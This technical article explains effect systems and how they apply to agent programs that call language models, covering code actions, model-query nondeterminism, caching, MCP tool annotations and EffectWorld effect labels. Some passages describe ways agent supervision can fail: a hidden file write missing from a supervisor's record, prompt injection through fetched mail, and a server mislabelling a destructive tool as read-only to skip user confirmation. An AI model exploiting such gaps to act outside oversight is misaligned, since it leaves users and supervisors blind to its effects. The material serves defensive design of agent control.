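# Separating pure and effectful steps in programs that call language models

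## Pure and effectful steps in a program that calls a language model

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as fetching a page, editing a file or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Some of the program's steps are pure: they only compute, for example by comparing strings or adding numbers, and change nothing outside the program. Effectful steps interact with something outside it, such as a mail server, a disk or another model. Programming language researchers have worked on separating the two since the 1980s. Their methods now matter for agents because a program is easier to speed up, supervise and audit when people can see which steps are effectful.

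A step is effectful if it affects or depends on anything outside the program. Sending a mail, printing a line, writing a file and querying a model are all effectful. So are listing a mailbox and reading the clock, because a program that does either twice may get different results. The *side effect* entry in nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, uses a narrower definition that covers only the modification of some state and so leaves out steps that only read.

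Code is pure when its result depends only on its inputs and it has no effect. Pure code can still loop forever or stop with an error on a string it cannot parse. Language theorists often count these as effects, as *Programming with Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2012) does. But neither interacts with anything outside the program, so someone controlling an agent can treat both as ordinary bugs.

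*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a programming language for agents, divides an agent program into internal code and external calls. Internal code is pure and decides which external calls to make and with what arguments. External calls leave the program, and only they may have effects. *QUASAR* counts queries to other models as external calls, though not everyone does.

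### Single tool calls and code actions

In the older and still more common kind of agent, the model issues one tool call at a time. It writes the tool's name and arguments as an object in JSON, a plain-text data format. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model reads, and the model then generates the next call. The boundary between pure and effectful steps is obvious, since every JSON object is a tool call. But there is almost nothing to inspect on the pure side, because any comparing or adding between calls happens inside the model.

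A code action is a short program that the model writes and a runtime executes, in place of one tool call at a time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed writing these programs in Python. They argued that code has control flow and data flow, so a single action can keep an intermediate result in a variable and combine several tools with loops and conditions. For most of the models they tested, code matched or outperformed JSON and free text. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, restate the best results as 20% higher task success and 30% fewer turns on tasks with several tools.

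Patel and colleagues then ran the comparison on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark of function calling. A model scored on a task only if it made every required call with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 did at least as well with code. The largest gain was 10.6 percentage points, for two models of the GPT-5.6 family, but many of the other gains are smaller than the margin of error of about four points. Three OpenAI models lost roughly 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, so anything longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Patel and colleagues interpret the split as one between older and newer generations, but the release dates do not fully fit that interpretation. One of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which does not have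 the fault.

The case for code is stronger when there are many calls. On chains of twelve or more dependent calls, code led by 18.8 points. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task needed somewhere between 70 and 72 of them at once, but with code it issued all 100 in the largest test. The chain result comes from only 52 tasks, and their tools were stand-ins that returned their own arguments without contacting a service, so the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. These tasks measure whether a model can write the right calls, but not how well a script handles an unexpected response from a real service.

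Code actions thus make an agent's logic visible, but in the usual languages they blur the boundary that JSON calls made obvious. In Python, a call to a function that parses a number looks the same as a call to one that sends an email. Their signatures show at most the types of their arguments and results. Any function may open a file or a network connection, either directly or through the functions it calls, and importing a module runs whatever code it contains. In Bash, nearly every line starts another program, and the syntax doesn't distinguish a command that sorts text from one that uploads it. Tate and Leijen (2010) complained more generally that most languages let programmers use side effects freely, although unknown and unrestricted effects cause many software problems.

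Mell and colleagues avoid this problem by running the program in a different language, Quasar. The model still writes Python, but only a subset that excludes features such as classes, and a compiler translates it into Quasar. Internal code in Quasar has no operation that reaches outside the program. Everything else, including any Python library, is an external call. In their tests with GPT-5, the restriction barely reduced accuracy. On 93 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style agent work, accuracy was 64.5% with unrestricted Python and 63.4% with the subset, a difference of one task. On a set of questions about photographs, it was 71.8% and 71.4%. When they fed the compiler's error messages back to the model, accuracy rose above the Python figure on both sets, but the runs with unrestricted Python did not include a similar retry.

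### The invoice program

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through four recent mails, find the unpaid invoices and tell the accounts department what they come to. As a code action:

```python
mails = list_mails(limit=4)
total = 0
for mail in mails:
    if ask_model("Is this an unpaid invoice? Answer yes or no.", mail) == "yes":
        total = total + parse_amount(mail)
send_mail("accounts", "Unpaid invoices: " + str(total))
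```

Three lines of the program contain an external call, but the program makes six calls when it runs. It calls `list_mails` once, `ask_model` once for each of the four mails, and `send_mail` once. Everything else is pure: the loop, the comparison with "yes", the addition, the conversion of the total to text, and `parse_amount`, which finds the amount of money in a mail. Given the same four mails and the same four answers, the pure part always produces the same total and the same message to the accounts department.

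An agent that made tool calls one at a time could do the same job. It would request the list, read the emails, and most likely judge them and add up the amounts in the text it generates before calling the send tool. The user would see a total but no separate addition step to check.

### The union rule

The basic rule for tracking effects is short. The effects of a sequence are the union of the effects of its parts, and a function inherits the effects of whatever it calls. Wadler and Thiemann, in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads* (2003), set the rule out for a small formal language in which every expression has both a type and a set of possible effects. Defining a function has no effect, because nothing runs yet. The effects of its body go onto the function's type, where they wait until someone applies the function. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, called this the latent effect.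 With eff(e) for the effects of an expression e, the rules that the invoice program needs are:

```
eff(a; b)                =  eff(a) ∪ eff(b)
eff(if c then a else b)  =  eff(c) ∪ eff(a) ∪ eff(b)
eff(f(x))                =  eff(f) ∪ eff(x) ∪ latent(f)
```

The label of a conditional includes the effects of both branches because, in general, nobody can know before the program runs which branch it will take. The label is therefore an upper bound, so a program may do less than its label allows but, if the rules are sound, never more. A loop has only the effects of its body and of the expression it loops over.

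In the invoice program, the rules apply to the innermost expressions first. Let the latent effect of `list_mails` be {read mailbox}, that of `ask_model` be {query model}, and that of `send_mail` be {send mail}. These effect labels are declarations attached to external calls, and their level of detail varies between real systems. `parse_amount` has the empty set as its latent effect. The conditional inside the loop then has the effect {query model}, and the whole program has the effect {read mailbox, query model, send mail}.

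Now suppose that whoever wrote `parse_amount` wanted a record for debugging and left this in:

```python
def parse_amount(mail):
    amount = find_sum_of_money(mail)
    open("amounts.log", "a").write(str(amount) + "\n")
    return amount
```

`parse_amount` returns the same numbers as before, so a test that checks only return values will pass. But its body now writes a file, so its latent effect changes from the empty set to {write file}. The call to `parse_amount` takes on this effect, as do the conditional around the call, the loop, and finally the whole program, whose label becomes {read mailbox, query model, write file, send mail}. A reader can see from this label that the program may write a file without opening `parse_amount`, even if the write were ten functions further down. The label stays the same on days when none of the four mails is an invoice and `parse_amount` never runs,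 because it covers what the program may do on any day.

The union rule also discards the order of effects and the number of times each occurs. Wadler and Thiemann require the union of effects to be commutative and idempotent, so order makes no difference and adding an effect twice is the same as adding it once. A program that sends one mail can therefore have the same label as a program that sends five hundred. A program that sends a fixed greeting and then reads the mailbox can also have the same label as one that reads the mailbox and then sends what it found. For an agent with access to private mail, the second difference matters most. Effect systems that keep the order exist, but *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems* (2021) describes the field's general understanding as largely limited to systems in which order is irrelevant.

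### Where the idea came from

Lucassen's MIT thesis, written under David Gifford, was about the divide between functional languages, whose expressions have no side effects, and imperative languages, whose expressions may have them. He wanted to combine both in one language, with a compiler that could tell which fragments of a program were functional and which were imperative. Every expression would have a type, describing the sort of value it may return, and an effect, describing what it may do to the computer's memory. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented the approach to the wider field. Lucassen and Gifford were designing for parallel computers, not for security, and they used effects to discover which expressions had to wait for which others. In the thesis, two expressions interfere if one may write to a memory location that the other may read or write. A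 compiler can run two expressions that do not interfere at the same time or in either order.

Compilers already had ways to work out a procedure's side effects, but these required information in advance about which procedures call which. In a language where programs can pass procedures around as values, no compiler can work that out in general. Lucassen therefore had the programmer declare each procedure's latent effect, so the compiler only had to verify the declarations and carry each one to every place where the procedure might run. An agent's runtime has a similar problem with tools whose source code it cannot read. It can use a declaration of a tool's effects, but often cannot verify it.

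Declarations are tedious to write, which seems to have held effect systems back. In *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference*, Talpin and Jouvelot showed how a compiler can infer effects much as it infers types. Even so, in *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller found only one effect system in a widespread industrial language, Java's checked exceptions, which require a method to list the errors it may raise. They blamed verbosity for the lack of others.

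Haskell is a purely functional language, and its designers needed a way to do input and output without giving up purity. *Imperative functional programming* (Peyton Jones and Wadler, 1993) showed how to do this with monads, a construction that Eugenio Moggi had brought from mathematics into the theory of programming. When a program evaluates a Haskell expression that deals with the outside world, it gets a description of an action, with a type marked `IO`, and does not yet perform the action. A pure `parse_amount`, which takes a mail and returns a number, has the type `Mail -> Double`. If it also wrote to the log file, it would need the type `Mail -> IO Double`, and every function that used it would have to change to match, so the write would be hard to hide.

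The separation also affects the order in which steps may run. According to *Basic Input/Output (2003)*, a chapter of the Haskell language definition, only data dependencies constrain the order in which a program evaluates expressions, while actions need a well-defined order. However, Wadler and Thiemann point out that Haskell uses the single type `IO` for all input and output, so the type doesn't distinguish reading a mailbox from emptying it. Their paper attaches sets of effects to the monad and shows that effect systems and monads correspond almost rule for rule.

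The third line of work treats an effect as an abstract operation, such as "query the model", and defines what it does in a separate piece of code. Gordon Plotkin and John Power developed the algebraic theory of such operations in the early 2000s, and Plotkin and Matija Pretnar added effect handlers in 2009. Bauer and Pretnar built a language, Eff, around the idea. When an Eff program reaches an operation, control passes to the nearest enclosing handler for it. The handler receives the operation's argument and the continuation, which is the rest of the computation. It can supply a result and let the program continue, or it can discard the continuation. If no handler takes the operation, built-in code at the top level does the actual reading or printing.

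The six-line invoice program could therefore run unchanged against a real model, stored answers or a handler that refuses every send. Eff, as Bauer and Pretnar described it in 2012, did not record effects in its types, so handlers could control a program's effects while it ran, but a reader could not learn those effects from the types beforehand. Other languages combine handlers with effect types, and their compilers can reject a program with effects outside a permitted set.

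### Why the boundary matters for control

To control what an agent does to the world, Mell and colleagues' access control checks the program's external calls against the user's policy. This is enough because Quasar confines effects to those calls. In the invoice program, a supervisor would check six calls: one listing, four questions to a model, and one mail with a recipient and a text. The supervisor doesn't need to watch the loop or the addition for this purpose. A mistake there could produce a wrong total, but that total can reach the accounts department only as an argument of `send_mail`, where the supervisor can see it.

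A supervisor that watches every external call therefore sees everything the program did to the outside world, provided that everything crossing the boundary is marked. In plain Python, the version of `parse_amount` that writes to a log file breaks that condition. If two of the four mails are unpaid invoices, the supervisor's record still shows six calls, all permitted, but omits the two lines added to `amounts.log`.

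## Whether a model query counts as an effect

A model query leaves the program, so by the definition used here it is an external call. Yet `ask_model` in the invoice program looks like a function from a prompt to a text, and the mailbox is the same after the call as before it. The classification matters because a runtime or an optimising compiler may do things with pure code that it may not do with effectful code. Each of these permissions depends on a different property of pure functions:

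| Property | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Storing an answer for reuse (caching), and merging identical calls into one |
| The call changes no state | Dropping a call whose result nobody uses, and retrying after a failure |
| The call sends no data to another party | Passing it a secret |
| The call costs next to nothing | Running it before knowing whether the program needs it |
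| The order of calls does not matter | Reordering calls, or running them at the same time |

A model query has only some of the five properties that adding two numbers has. Which ones it has depends on who runs the model and with what settings.

### Whether the same prompt gives the same answer

Most queries give varying answers by design. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a four-token example in which the top token has a probability of 0.45 at temperature 2, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software usually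 takes the top token instead of drawing one at random.

The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output is determined by its starting state. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe the generated text as a function of the model's probabilities and the generator's state. If two copies of a model start from the same prompt and state, and their arithmetic agrees exactly, they produce the same text. In that sense a query is a pure function with a hidden second argument. Some providers let callers set this argument, called a seed, but may promise only to try to reproduce the same output, because their servers can change.

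Queries to a hosted model usually aren't repeatable even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, though many programmers assume they are. The common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many additions at once, finishes them in an unpredictable order. The order can change a sum because computers round the result of every addition. In ordinary double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

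Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post of September 2025, showed that this explanation is incomplete. In its test, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results that were identical to the last bit. For an input of a fixed size, the order of additions can be fixed too. But a server processes requests from different users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the GPU's routines split long sums into blocks, and so the order in which they round. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the Thinking Machines post saying that ordinary processors have the same problem. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one scores highest,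 and everything the model generates afterwards then builds on a different token.

A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum reports a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on standard serving software, produced 80 different completions. With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, the prompt produced only one. Exact repetition is therefore possible, though somewhat slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem and describes a method with lower overhead, LLM-42, which generates text in the normal way, verifies it and goes back where the verification fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need to repeat exactly. Both methods have to be set up on the server, which a program that calls a hosted model usually does not control, and Mandl,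 Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, still describe variation under supposedly deterministic settings as a feature of conventional serving.

How much variation between runs matters depends on the question. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities across several models, GPUs and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An obvious invoice should therefore get the same "yes" nearly every time, while an email that could be either an invoice or a reminder may not.

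Mandl and colleagues argue that two answers should count as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use, not only if their text is identical. In the invoice program, the only such property is whether the answer equals "yes". The answers "no" and "No, this is a newsletter" are therefore equivalent, and the variation is harmless. But "yes" and "Yes." are not equivalent, and if the model answers "Yes.", the program will leave an invoice out of the total.

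### Five votes merged into one

Some programs depend on the variation. Suppose a programmer does not trust a single answer about a difficult mail, so the program asks five times at a temperature above zero and takes the majority:

```python
votes = 0
for i in range(5):
    if ask_model("Is this an unpaid invoice? Answer yes or no.", mail) == "yes":
        votes = votes + 1
unpaid = votes >= 3
```

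All five calls have the same arguments. Optimising compilers routinely compute a repeated pure expression once and reuse the result, so a compiler with `ask_model` on its list of pure functions could turn the program into this:

```python
answer = ask_model("Is this an unpaid invoice? Answer yes or no.", mail)
votes = 5 if answer == "yes" else 0
unpaid = votes >= 3
```

For real pure functions the two programs are equivalent. Here they are not. Say the model answers correctly 70% of the time on this mail, independently on each call. The majority of five is then right with probability

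```
10 · 0.7³ · 0.3²  +  5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3  +  0.7⁵  ≈  0.84
```

The merged program is right 70% of the time, and its vote is always unanimous. The unanimity may do more damage than the change in accuracy. If the programmer had added a rule to send any 3–2 split to a person, the original program would have sent about 44% of such mails, and the merged program would send none. The merged program also has no visible failures, and its bill is 80% lower.

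A cache can have the same result without any compiler. DSPy is a Python framework for building programs out of model calls. Its documentation page *Language Models* says that DSPy caches calls by default, so repeating a call returns the same output. A plain loop that makes the same call five times therefore collects five copies of one answer. The cache can also make a retry useless, because a program that asks again after failing to parse the first answer gets the same text back. To get a new answer, the documentation tells the programmer to set a non-zero temperature and pass a unique number, the `rollout_id`. This amounts to making the hidden argument visible. Five calls with different numbers have different inputs, so the cache can store each answer without spoiling the vote.

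NVIDIA's *Response Cache* describes a cache for model calls and tool results with a safer default. The cache accepts only requests that explicitly set the temperature to zero, unless a developer turns on caching for sampled answers. Under this default, the five votes would remain separate calls. Voting at temperature zero has little purpose, since the answers differ only because of how requests are batched.

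### State, order and cost

If a model service keeps no state between requests, a program cannot tell from later answers whether an earlier query took place. A runtime can therefore drop a query whose answer the program never uses. It can also retry a query after a lost connection, whereas retrying `send_mail` would be risky because the first mail may have gone out. The second answer may differ from the first, but this does no harm if the program never received the first.

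A model query counts as an effect if the service carries over context from earlier conversations. Each prompt then becomes part of the input to later queries, so dropping, repeating or reordering queries can change later answers. A query can also have outside effects if the model has its own tools. For example, a request to an agent that can send mail has to be treated as a call that may send mail.

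Without memory, the order of queries hardly matters. The one small exception comes from how servers batch requests. If the invoice program sends its four questions at once instead of one at a time, they may share a batch, and the rounding may change. But other users' requests already affect every query in the same way, so a program that can tolerate a hosted model can tolerate this.

A query differs from an addition most plainly in the money and time it takes. Providers charge for the use of hosted models, and queries are slow. *PopPy* (Mell, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports single queries of up to 29 seconds in a program that searches for arithmetic expressions. Tools merge and cache queries by default to save money, even where this can ruin a vote. Saving money is also a reason not to run a query before the program is known to need it. An optimiser may evaluate a pure expression early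 and throw the result away. Nobody would notice this with additions, but with queries the user pays for the discarded answers. Mell and colleagues accept such extra work in one of Quasar's optional modes, which is designed to measure how uncertain a result is. When a model's answer could be either true or false, the interpreter runs both branches of the conditional, including any queries they contain.

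Early evaluation can also bypass a condition that the programmer wrote to protect someone. For example, if a program contains the line `if customer_agreed: ask_model(question, mail)`, an optimiser that moves the query ahead of the test sends the mail to the model whether or not the customer agreed.

### Where the prompt goes

A query to a hosted model sends the prompt to the company that runs the model. The invoice program sends the provider four complete mails to get four short answers. This happens regardless of the temperature, the order of the calls, or whether the service retains them. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the mails stay there. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that people often give coding agents access to a whole project directory, including passwords and access keys, and that an agent built on another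 company's model may send these to a provider the user has no reason to trust.

Caches create a similar problem on a smaller scale. NVIDIA warns developers not to share one cache between customers who do not trust each other. For example, an unusually fast answer could reveal to one customer that another had already asked the same question.

### How four systems classify a query

Quasar treats a model query like any other external call, so Mell and colleagues' access control asks the user to approve the invoice program's four model queries as well as the mail it sends. A user worried only about outgoing mail would want to see just the call that sends it, but one worried about the model provider reading the mailbox would want to see every call.

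PopPy, which speeds up ordinary Python programs by running their external calls in parallel, distinguishes between external calls by whether they must stay in order. A query is external but independent of other calls, so it may start early, while printed lines must appear in their original order. PopPy guarantees that a program makes the same external calls as it would in standard Python, apart from permitted changes of order, so it can't merge the five votes into fewer queries. Programmers who want fewer queries have to write the code for that themselves. For example, the arithmetic search program keeps a set of expressions it has already scored and gives any repeat a score of zero without querying the model again.

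In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, agents write their actions in Scala and can call a `chat` function that counts as pure. Pure here means that the function holds no capability, an unforgeable value that code must have to write a file or open a connection. The compiler can check that agent code cannot use `chat` to set off further effects, but it cannot check that the service behind `chat` discards each prompt before the next one arrives. Odersky and colleagues state this as a condition that the system's builders must meet. They also let secrets go only to a separate model that the user trusts, which ran locally in their main experiments.

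Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, go furthest in treating a query as a function. Their Haskell library has a function `agent` that asks a model for a program, checks the program's type and runs it. The result has whatever type the surrounding code needs. If that type is a whole number, the generated program is not allowed any effects, and the whole call has the same type as a sum, although it contacts a model provider. In their proof, the model is an oracle, an arbitrary function from a prompt to a program. They leave out the model's randomness because they want to show that certain tool calls cannot happen, whatever program the model writes. For cases where a developer needs the same answer each time, Zhou and colleagues suggest a wrapper that caches answers, which would suit a reproducible test but not the majority vote.

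These classifications don't conflict, because whether a model query counts as pure depends on the purpose of the classification. For scheduling, a query to a service without memory can count as pure, so the four questions in the invoice program may run in any order. For caching, the classification depends on whether the program can reuse an earlier answer or needs a fresh sample. For confidentiality, a query to a hosted model is an effect like `send_mail`, because both deliver text to someone else. An email that must not go to an outside company must not go into the prompt either.

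## Labels that say what an external call does

If a runtime marks external calls only as effectful, `list_mails`, `ask_model` and `send_mail` all get the same mark, and a supervisor cannot tell which of the invoice program's six calls deserves attention. John De Goes, a developer who promotes the Scala library ZIO, made a general case against such marks in *Effect Tracking Is Commercially Worthless*, a blog post from May 2020 or earlier. He argues that developers who have any idea what a function is for already know, with high certainty, whether it has side effects. The mark also does little for developers who don't know what a function is for, because knowing that it has effects does not reveal its purpose.

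De Goes rejects finer labels too. He imagines a version of Java in which programmers list the outside systems that each method touches, such as the file system or the clock, and a build tool verifies the lists. He expects the information to be worth less than the effort of writing it down. He cites a purity checker for Java that found almost no commercial users, and the language PureScript, whose designers dropped its fine-grained effect types. His objection is largely to the effort, because he would welcome an editor button that showed a function's outside interactions without anyone having to write labels.

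Haskell programmers discussed the post in an online chat, archived as *Effect tracking is worthless* (Wendt, Schmits and colleagues). Torsten Schmits objected that intuition about a function doesn't extend to the functions it calls. For example, the name `parse_amount` doesn't reveal whether the function writes to a log file. Chris Wendt was more sympathetic to De Goes. In *The cost of enforcing purity in Haskell* (2020), he describes replacing many `IO` functions in his own commercial program with versions that hide their effects. One replacement caused an infinite loop and some control functions broke, but afterwards he thought the code for preserving purity had been unnecessary.

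Two of De Goes's assumptions don't hold for an agent's runtime. He assumes a reader who knows what the function is for, but a runtime has to select whether to run a call, prompt the user or retry without that information, so it needs a property it can test. He also assumes that programmers have to annotate everything, but in an agent program with pure internal code, only the external calls need annotations, and the union rule supplies the other labels.

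### The four MCP annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which agents discover and call tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, which is part of the agent's software, fetches the list and makes the calls. Since the protocol's revision of March 2025, a server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explain the labels and what a client might do with them:

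| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client may do if it trusts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not just add to it | true | If true, warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
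| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | If true, treat the output as untrusted |

The defaults are the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may be destructive, unsafe to repeat, and able to bring in text from strangers. The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that modify something. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# gives web search as an example of an open-world tool and memory access as a closed-world one.

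A read-only tool can still be dangerous. Anyone can email the user, so `list_mails` may return a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. The danger also depends on the other tools in the session. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with `list_mails` and `send_mail` has all three, although neither tool provides all three alone.

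The MCP specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A server faces no penalty for a false label. It can declare `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that deletes files, and a client that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools will then run it without the user's approval. The server would be deciding the outcome of a permission check that is supposed to control it. When contributors reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

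A client can ignore labels from an untrusted server without losing safety, because it treats unlabeled tools as destructive by default. Acting on a destructive label would add no precautions. Only reassuring labels, such as read-only or idempotent, could change what the client does.

A company that runs its own MCP servers can reasonably use their annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. Annotations from a server that a user found on the internet are informational at best. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients do not make this distinction and treat installation as a sign of trust. By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new or related annotations, including labels for secrets and for unsafe output. The number is given as six in the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that examines such proposals.

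### What registered tools declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how servers use the four annotations. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. The census leaves out 9,454 servers with no remote address, which would have to run locally. Of the servers queried, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so their figures describe the declared annotations, not whether they are accurate.

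Overall, 74.0% of tools have at least one annotation and 61.7% have all four. One publisher raises both figures because it supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four fields on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% have no annotation and only 30.3% have all four.

Missing labels are a practical problem for clients that warn users about destructive tools. Only 3.1% of all tools declare a destructive operation, while 26.0% have no annotations and so count as destructive by default. A client that strictly followed the defaults would warn about at least eight unlabelled tools for every tool declared destructive. Without the large publisher, the ratio is about fifteen to one. Users who see many needless warnings may stop reading them, which gives client developers a reason to relax the defaults. Hungerford and colleagues report that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

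Even complete and accurate annotations leave out much of what a runtime needs. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which calls that each succeed can together produce a wrong result, and ask what a tool's interface would have to provide to rule out each one. The MCP annotations do not fully meet any of these requirements. The idempotent hint partly addresses duplicated effects, but it supplies no key that a service could use to recognise a repeated request. The annotations also cannot express how to find out whether a call took effect, how to undo it, or which calls may be reordered.

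In one of their examples, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. Correct MCP labels on both tools would indicate that each one changes something and reaches an outside company, but not that the runtime could have requested a price before booking or should have booked the refundable item first.

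### Effects by consequence

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, published in October, built a simulated office and online shop called EffectWorld, whose tools declare more. Each tool has one of four effects, a flag for idempotence, and a footprint, which names the resources it reads and writes. Each effect comes with a rule for the agent:

| Effect | Meaning | Examples | Rule for the agent |
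|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Do not call it for a value already known |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Find events, get an order | Do not repeat it unless something has written in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Move an event, add to the cart | Read the state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send a mail, place an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

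EffectWorld classifies sending a mail as destructive, although the mailbox only gains a message. Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write from destructive operations by their consequences, and a mail can't be undone once its recipients have read it. MCP instead distinguishes adding from destroying, and Hungerford and colleagues advise server authors to set `destructiveHint: false` on operations that only add. A server author could therefore honestly label `send_mail` as non-destructive, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would send the total to the accounts department without a warning.

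Trofimov and Novikov support the stricter view with the example of a supplier who acts on an agent's offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier has already done. For the same reason, a call is not reversible just because there is a tool for undoing it.

Reversibility can also vary between calls to the same tool. One booking service may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets, and the shop in EffectWorld won't cancel an order that has shipped. A fixed label has to cover the worst case or it will sometimes be wrong. EffectWorld's own labels are debatable. For example, creating a calendar event counts as a write, but some of the office tasks involve inviting another person, who could see the invitation before anyone corrects it.

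Whether a call is idempotent doesn't depend on whether it is destructive. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, since cancelling it again changes nothing further. Adding an item to the cart is easy to correct but not idempotent, because a second call adds a second item.

With these declarations, a program can check an agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its calls, without a human or another model as judge. Kovalenko and Redchych call a trace effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

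- Every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed.
- The agent never repeats a write that is not idempotent.
- Before every write, the agent has read the state that the write changes.

By this definition, the invoice program is not effect-safe, because it sends mail without asking the user. It would have to show them the recipient and total and get their approval before calling `send_mail`. Resending the mail after a lost connection would also break the condition on repeated writes.

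An effect-safe trace can still include a wrong action. The simulated user in EffectWorld approves every proposal it recognises, including those to act on the wrong item. In one test, a trained model deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 cases. The conditions for effect safety ensure that a real user would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

### When two calls may change places

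A footprint is a pattern that the runtime fills in from a call's arguments. In EffectWorld, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call for event 17 has the footprint `event:17`. `find_events` reads `event:*`, where the star stands for every event, because a search has to look at all of them. If an argument's value is not yet available, the runtime uses a star in its place.

Two calls may be swapped if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. This is the rule that Lucassen used in his thesis for expressions that share a computer's memory, applied to calendars and shopping carts. With R for the resources that a call reads and W for those that it writes, calls a and b may change places if

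```
W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) = ∅    and    W(b) ∩ (R(a) ∪ W(a)) = ∅
```

For a search and an update of event 17, the footprints are:

```
find_events(...)                 R = {event:*}     W = {}
update_event(event_id=17, ...)   R = {event:17}    W = {event:17}
```

The search writes nothing, so it cannot affect the update. But the update writes `event:17`, which is one of the events the search reads, so the two calls conflict and must keep their order. For instance, if the update moves the event from Thursday to Friday, a search for Thursday's events finds it only if the search runs first.

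Two searches can run in either order because neither writes. Updates to events 17 and 23 can too, because their footprints do not overlap. If the program has not yet determined which event to update, the update's footprint is `event:*`, and the call conflicts with every other call that reads or writes an event. Once the program has the event number, most of these conflicts disappear.

Trofimov and Novikov stress that whether two calls may be reordered depends on both calls, so a label on a single tool cannot fully express it. Footprints avoid most of this difficulty because the runtime can work out whether two calls may be reordered from the separate footprints declared for their tools. EffectWorld's office has 18 tools, so it needs only 18 footprints to cover 171 pairs, including each tool paired with itself.

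The rule can be too cautious. Two calls that each add one to the same counter conflict under it, although their order does not affect the total.

The rule also depends on complete footprints. The flight and the hotel appear to touch separate resources, so the rule would let a runtime book them in either order. They conflict under the rule only if both footprints include the trip's budget. An airline's tool has no information about that budget, so the user's own software would have to add it to the footprints.

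Hidden state causes a similar problem, since a footprint can include only state that is visible to the runtime. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may help. According to its change list, the protocol no longer has sessions, and servers that keep state between calls must issue explicit handles that clients pass as ordinary arguments. A footprint could use these handles to identify the state.

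Footprints can also show that a call is unnecessary. If a program runs the same search twice and nothing has written to an event in between, the second search should return the same result. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote an optimiser that removes such repeats, drops reads whose results are never used, and combines several single-item calls into one batch call. On their basic set of office tasks, it cut deliberately wasteful plans from an average of 4.52 calls per task to 2.11, the same as the best plans. It removed writes and destructive calls only when merging several into one batch call. In a real office, though, a colleague might change an event between two searches, and the footprints of the agent's own calls would not show that change.

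### A model trained on labelled tools

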